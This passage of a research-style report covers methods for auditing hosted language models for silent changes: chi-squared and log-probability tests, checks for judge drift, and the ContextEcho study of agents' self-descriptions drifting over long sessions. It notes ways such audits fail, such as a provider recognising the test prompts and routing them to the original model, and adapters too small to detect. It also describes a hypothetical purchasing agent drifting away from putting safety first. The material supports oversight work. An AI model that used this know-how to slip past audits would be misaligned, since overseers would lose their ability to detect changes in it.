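Suppose the trusted model chose blue 700 times and green 300 times, while the suspect service chose each 25 times. Then χ² is about 8.9, and a difference this large would occur by chance with probability p = 0.0028. The method combines the p-values from J prompts as

T = (1/J) Σ tan[π(½ − p<sub>j</sub>)], with a combined p of ½ − arctan(T)/π.

Very small p-values dominate T, so a large difference on one prompt can make the combined p-value small even when the results on the other prompts are uninformative. If the other four p-values were all 0.5, the combined p-value would be 0.014.

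Miao and colleagues tried all 240 ways of substituting one of 16 models for another. When they examined four of the models more closely, a test using 250 requests was right more than 99.5% of the time and cost less than five cents. An operator can use the same method to check whether a service has changed, but only if they collected reference answers from it before the suspected change.

More sensitive tests use the few prompts for which two tokens are almost equally likely to begin a model's answer. With random sampling turned off, the model nearly always starts its answer to a given prompt with the same token, but for these prompts a tiny change in the model can alter which token comes first. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, found such prompts by trial and error and used them to check 53 hosted models daily for 23 days. Eight models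 showed a lasting change. One of these changes matched a public notice from the provider Together AI, which had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion parameters.

Some services also return the log-probabilities of possible tokens, which contain more information than the chosen token alone. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the single letter "x" every hour to 189 hosted models for over four months and tested whether the average log-probabilities had changed. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models with public weights. Two providers replied to their questions but would not give details. An operator who needs fixed weights can download a model with public weights and run it privately, but renting it from a host does not guarantee that the weights stay the same.

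They found no changes in 19 OpenAI models, even though Ristea and Mavroudis found OpenAI's fingerprints unstable. The two studies may have covered different models and dates. Many fingerprint changes may also reflect server adjustments that barely affect the output.

A positive result gives little information about the cause. Miao and colleagues state that their test cannot distinguish a substituted model from added retrieval, tools or other changes in how the provider serves it. A new hidden prompt can also produce a positive result when the weights are unchanged. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues cite cases from 2025 of altered system prompts in xAI's Grok and of infrastructure faults at Anthropic, which affected up to 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 and went unnoticed for weeks. A positive result also does not establish that the model's values have changed, because a model that picks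 colours differently may still treat price and safety exactly as before.

A negative result also has limits. Small adapters are hard to detect: in one small model, a single training step with an adapter changed the weights about 3,000 times less than a step of ordinary fine-tuning. A provider could also recognise the test prompts and send them to the original model. Fixed prompts without the agent's memory would miss any change that appears only in response to certain text, as the checkpoint comparisons showed. For the purchasing assistant, these tests are best used as an inexpensive first check. If they detect a change, the operator can rerun the test orders with a saved copy of the assistant's memory to see whether its choices have changed too.

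If a hosted model judges the agent's choices, an apparent change in the agent may come from a change in the judge. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) checks for this by having the judge repeatedly rescore a fixed set of answers that people have already rated. If its scores move away from the human ratings, the judge has changed. The method correctly attributed the change to the judge in all 60 runs after a silent version change, and in 110 of 120 runs after a change to a stricter scoring prompt.

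### Documented weight updates in products

OpenAI's accounts from 2025 describe weights that changed between releases, not while the model was in use. The company had released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT since May 2024, each with new training and a review before release. Users' ratings affected the weights, but the ratings were pooled, and everyone received the same new version. Anthropic's documentation, described at the start, likewise says that the weights behind an existing model name do not change. An agent whose weights changed while it worked would be much harder to audit, because no two tests would examine quite the same model.

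These two companies therefore document a series of separate model releases. Neither describes an agent that updates its weights while working for one customer, as the experimental systems TMEM and ENGRAM do. Other products may work differently, so an operator should ask whether its supplier trains on live use and whether each customer gets separate weights. If weights change only between releases, a shift within one session on one version must come from the context or another part of the service.

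### ContextEcho: an audit late in long sessions

*ContextEcho* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) looked for shifts of this kind using only public APIs and donated histories. Three people contributed sessions with the coding agent Claude Code, each thousands of turns long; the main session had 9,643 turns. The researchers copied the conversation at 12 points, asked each copy an unrelated question such as "What's your favorite programming language and why?", and then discarded the copy. They tested 23 models from ten organisations this way.

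A judge model scored each answer from 0, for a personal preference stated without reservation, to 3, for the standard reply that an AI assistant has no such preferences. A control copy read filler text of the same length. The drift gap is the average difference between the two over the set of questions:

Δ = average of (score after filler − score after the real session).

On five questions about coding, 17 of the 23 models had a gap of at least 0.30. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, 1.00, but the researchers tested it at only one point. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a gap of 0.83 and Claude Opus 4.1 had almost none. When the software summarised the conversation to save space, the gap grew about as often as it shrank.

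Much of this drift appeared early. Claude Sonnet 4.5 already had a gap of 0.68 after the first turn of the main session, compared with 0.84 after 1,500 turns. For that model, the kind of text in the context seems to have mattered more than hours of work. The scores measure how a model talks about itself, which is at most indirect evidence about its aims.

Ding and colleagues then inserted a single reminder of about 80 tokens just before the question. It told the model that it was an AI assistant without aesthetic preferences, and gave one example of a terse reply to a coding request. Scores rose almost to the maximum for nearly all the models. The averages for the four Claude models were:

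| Model | After filler | After the real session | Real session with reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.38 | 1.67 | 3.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.47 | 0.83 | 3.00 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.23 | 1.40 | 2.88 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 2.77 |

After the reminder (last column), every model went well past its control score (first column), including Opus 4.1, which had not drifted, so the reminder did not simply restore the original state. The reminder also supplied the answer, since a model that has just read that it has no aesthetic preferences can repeat this when someone asks for its favourite language, whatever effect the rest of the session has had on it. Ding and colleagues describe the reminder as a general boost to compliance and not a specific cure for drift.

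In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the effect lasted for at least 20 further turns, but the reminder was still in the context throughout. A further reason for caution is that behaviour and internal state do not always change together. In an experiment on Qwen 3 32B, pushing the model's internal activations back towards their usual pattern for an assistant did not return its visible answers to normal. That experiment changed the activations directly, so it is only indirect evidence about how a reminder affects them.

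The same applies to a reminder in the purchasing assistant's instructions to put safety first. It might bring cheap purchases down from 63 in 100 to the original 20 while every note about saving money stays in memory. The manufacturer would have to remove the reminder, start a new session and rerun the orders to find out whether the reminder had restored anything.
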